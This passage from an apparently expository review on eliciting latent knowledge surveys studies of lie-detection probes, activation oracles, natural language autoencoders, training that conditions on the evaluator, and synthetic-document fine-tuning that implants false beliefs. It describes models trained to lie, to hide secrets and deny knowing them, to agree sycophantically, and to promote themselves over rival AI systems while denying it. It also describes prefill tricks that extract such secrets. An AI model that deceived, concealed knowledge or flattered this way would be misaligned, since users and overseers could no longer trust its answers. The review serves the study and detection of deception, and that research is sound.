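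*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing for the human simulator, because it examines whether probes detect what is true or what the user expects to hear. It uses a dataset in which true statements violate the user's expectations and false ones meet them. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on this dataset and on lies that flatter the user.

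Probes sometimes miss information that is present in the activations. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. In the part built from questions about hazardous knowledge, the activations differ between lies and honest answers, but the only probe that detected the lies was one trained on the benchmark itself. Developers could train that probe only because they already knew which answers were lies.

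### Models trained to hide what they know

Quirky models make mistakes openly, whereas in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact and deny knowing it. One type gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction but refuses to reveal the instruction's content. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

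A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret. The most effective aid was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model finish the sentence. This and a similar trick revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less. None of the methods worked well for the secret word when the model was asked for it directly.

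Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct request without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it. A SmartVault predictor, by contrast, has to use the fact of the tampering to forecast the footage. The researchers also report that tools for reading activations looked unrealistically good in an earlier draft. They had trained some models on little besides the secret, which left traces of it everywhere, and the tools' advantage shrank once they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

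Before concluding that a detector has missed a lie, researchers need evidence that the model was lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might repeat the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only the cases where the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning. One of these models uses feminine word endings when it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, because it "knows" the user is a woman. If the user asks, it denies having any information about their gender.

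Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they had learned to tell in training. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
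| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies. This score overstates its ability, because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. On prompted lies, all the detectors did better with more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

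These experiments show that the first failure, a dishonest reporter, can occur in a trained network, and that current probes do not reliably fix it. They provide less evidence about how often it would arise by itself, because the experimenters rewarded concealment directly, while in ELK a reporter becomes dishonest because its human labellers cannot tell honest answers from dishonest ones.

### Reporters that answer in words

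An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. This makes it much more like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined than a probe is, since a probe gives only one number. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training an oracle on tasks with known answers, such as identifying the text around an activation, and then testing it on new tasks, such as naming a secret word that the other model has learned to hide.

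Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse if it trains on the same model it will later inspect. They trained models to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding some other word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

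Bersia and Gaintseva could still decode the word from inside the failing oracle with a linear probe, and they traced the failure to the later layers, where the oracle turns the information it has received into an answer. The oracle was not trained to conceal the word. It may have learned to ignore the word because the word was present in every training example and so never helped distinguish one answer from another. This closely parallels the first failure, since the information reaches the reporter and the reporter leaves it out. The effect was much weaker for models that had learned to refuse all questions about their secret, and every oracle had difficulty reading those models.

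A model meant to read another model's activations can also go wrong by ignoring them. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier work showed that existing tests for such readers can be solved from the conversation alone, and that the readers often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. A reader that works out its answer from the visible text behaves roughly like a human simulator.

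In *natural language autoencoders*, one model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward during training. The largest group of winning entries in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest was based on nearly the same idea.

The descriptions do reveal some latent knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. It did better in almost every test when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could get more from the text alone, so these attributes were hardly latent for it.

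*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that, for models trained to conceal a word, the autoencoders' descriptions state the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The prompts that asked for the secret words did not contain them, which is evidence against the suspicion that the autoencoders merely reproduce the model's input.

The weaknesses also match what the breaker would predict. The reward depends on reconstruction, and Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description could earn it by repeating the original text word for word. During training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period. The descriptions also contained many false claims, which Bazzani and Mossing reduced by having another model reward claims it could verify and penalise claims it could refute. Doing this throughout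 training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so they now do it only briefly at the end. Such a reward does not directly protect against false claims that the checking model cannot check, which are the ones that matter in ELK.

### Training with a description of the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* changes how the model learns to answer, rather than working with its activations. Each training prompt describes the person or mechanism that will judge the answer, including that evaluator's faults. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts and hope the model answers to suit that evaluator.

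In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether it is correct. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s is the evaluator's "suggestibility". During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If those values were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it. The reward would then not have favored honesty in a model that wasn't given s, which is the equal-loss problem again. A model that is given s can learn to correct the user when s is below 1 and agree when it is above 1.

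The researchers then told the model that suggestibility was zero, lower than any value in training. It accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for models trained without these descriptions or with shuffled ones. The 22% is an average over nine training runs, six of which learned to use the description while the other three stayed sycophantic. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed in 65% of cases, against about 50% for the controls. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, was even-handed in 82%.

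The addition test requires only a short extrapolation, since every value of s below 1 had already rewarded honesty. If a trick were beyond human understanding, no evaluator in training could have rewarded the right answer, so a model might learn to imitate the most careful evaluator people can describe, as a human simulator would. The experiments measure only the model's answers, so they do not show whether it was drawing on knowledge it had previously withheld.

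### How deeply can a model believe an implanted falsehood?

To study false beliefs, researchers need a model that is wrong about the world in a known way. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* produces one by training a model on thousands of AI-written textbook pages, news stories and other documents that take a falsehood for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each falsehood, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set implied that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

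Models used the implanted claims in direct answers, and also when they wrote code or estimated quantities several steps removed from the claims, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. They mostly kept these beliefs when told that they had just been trained on something false and should use common sense, and they defended them through four rounds of argument with another AI. More time to reason made almost no difference. Models held claims that contradict basic science less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

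Slocum and colleagues then examined the activations with two kinds of probe. They trained the first on ordinary true and false statements, and the second, stricter kind on examples of implanted falsehoods as well.

| Implanted falsehood | Example | Ordinary truth probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly accepts it | Detects none |
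| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly accepts it | Detects two of five |
| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly accepts it | Detects it |
| Flagrant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Much less likely to accept it | Detects it |

The ordinary probe classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false. This is the closest observed parallel to an honest reporter attached to a predictor with a false belief. The probe had been trained to recognise truth using unrelated facts, and it reproduced the model's corrupted beliefs. It would have misled an owner who relied on it, and making the probe more honest would not have helped.

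The parallel holds only if the probe tracks belief, which the result does not establish. When Slocum and colleagues stated the falsehoods in a persuasive prompt instead of training them into the model, the ordinary probe classified those as true too, although the model often abandoned them under pressure. The work on obedience and role-play also shows that a probe can easily learn something that only correlates with truth.

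The stricter probe's success suggests that most implanted falsehoods leave a detectable trace in the model. The trace may come from the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, rather than from a hidden awareness of the truth. The researchers could also train the probe on 20 known falsehoods planted in a smaller model, whereas the owner of a manipulated predictor would have no such examples. Even this probe found no difference between the most plausible falsehoods and genuine knowledge. These falsehoods are the closest experimental counterpart to a false belief with no truer one behind it, although a more complex probe might still find a difference.

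Checking whether a model has adopted an implanted belief involves the same difficulty as detecting lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to test an implanted belief with essentially the same methods they would use for any other belief. They know which documents they trained the model on, but not what it believes as a result.

### False beliefs that depend on the situation

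A manipulative hypothesis would distort only some forecasts, whereas the models that Slocum and colleagues trained treat their falsehoods as true in every context. A follow-up paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), comes closer to the first pattern. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about many falsehoods, with each document preceded by a marked statement of the falsehood. They then put a new falsehood in the same place in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model treated the new falsehood as its own knowledge 9% of the time, and a model trained on 10,000 falsehoods did so 86% of the time. Without the statement in the prompt, training on a falsehood did not make the model more likely to assert it.

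Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were more frequent when the original model processed a false statement, but in the trained model they were no more frequent for a marked falsehood than for a truth. The same network could therefore give the ordinary answer in one situation and the false one in another, with no sign of doubt in the tool's output.

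This is weaker evidence of belief than it first appears. When challenged, the model backed down more often than one trained on a single falsehood, and it might represent doubt in a form that the tool does not translate. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the falsehood without mentioning where it came from. They warn that this could have taught it to stop mentioning the source without strengthening its belief. The model was also small, and they expect larger ones might be harder to convince.

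Playing a character has a much smaller effect on the activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures, such as Darwin, who accepted claims now known to be false. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by 0.05. More thorough training in the character's outlook raised it by 0.12.

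The largest shift came from training that was not meant to implant those beliefs. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples may start to behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B this way raised the score of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model believes it. If the probes do measure belief, training can distort a model's picture of the world as a side effect. The distortion fits the model's new character, but nothing in the experiment suggests that a process inside the model created it to influence a later decision.

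### A falsehood without a manipulator

In the implanted-belief experiments, the falsehood spreads because it is in the training data, so a model that accepts it predicts the documents better. A manipulative hypothesis, by contrast, would have to arise from accurate data and gain weight by predicting that data well. The experiments are therefore evidence about what an honest reporter reads from a corrupted predictor, not about whether ordinary training would corrupt it. None of them involved searching a trained predictor for manipulative hypotheses, so they do not test the theoretical case for expecting such hypotheses in neural networks.

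An implanted falsehood also stays as the experimenters made it. It doesn't take effect only in forecasts that nobody will check, and it can't adapt to a probe. The experimenters have a copy of the model from before they changed it. Sutradhar and Roger fitted their translation tool to that copy and compared the two models' activations. If a manipulative hypothesis had been part of a predictor since early in training, its developers might have no capable, uncorrupted version to compare it with.

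The models trained to lie have something closer to an agenda. One model that Cooney and colleagues built subtly promotes itself over rival AI systems and denies doing so. But the researchers chose that behaviour and trained the model directly to show it, and the model's beliefs are accurate on the point it lies about, so it is an example of the first failure, dishonest reporting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that researchers might combine the two methods to produce models that believe false things and also lie about them. A detector that exposed such a model's lie would still recover only the false belief.
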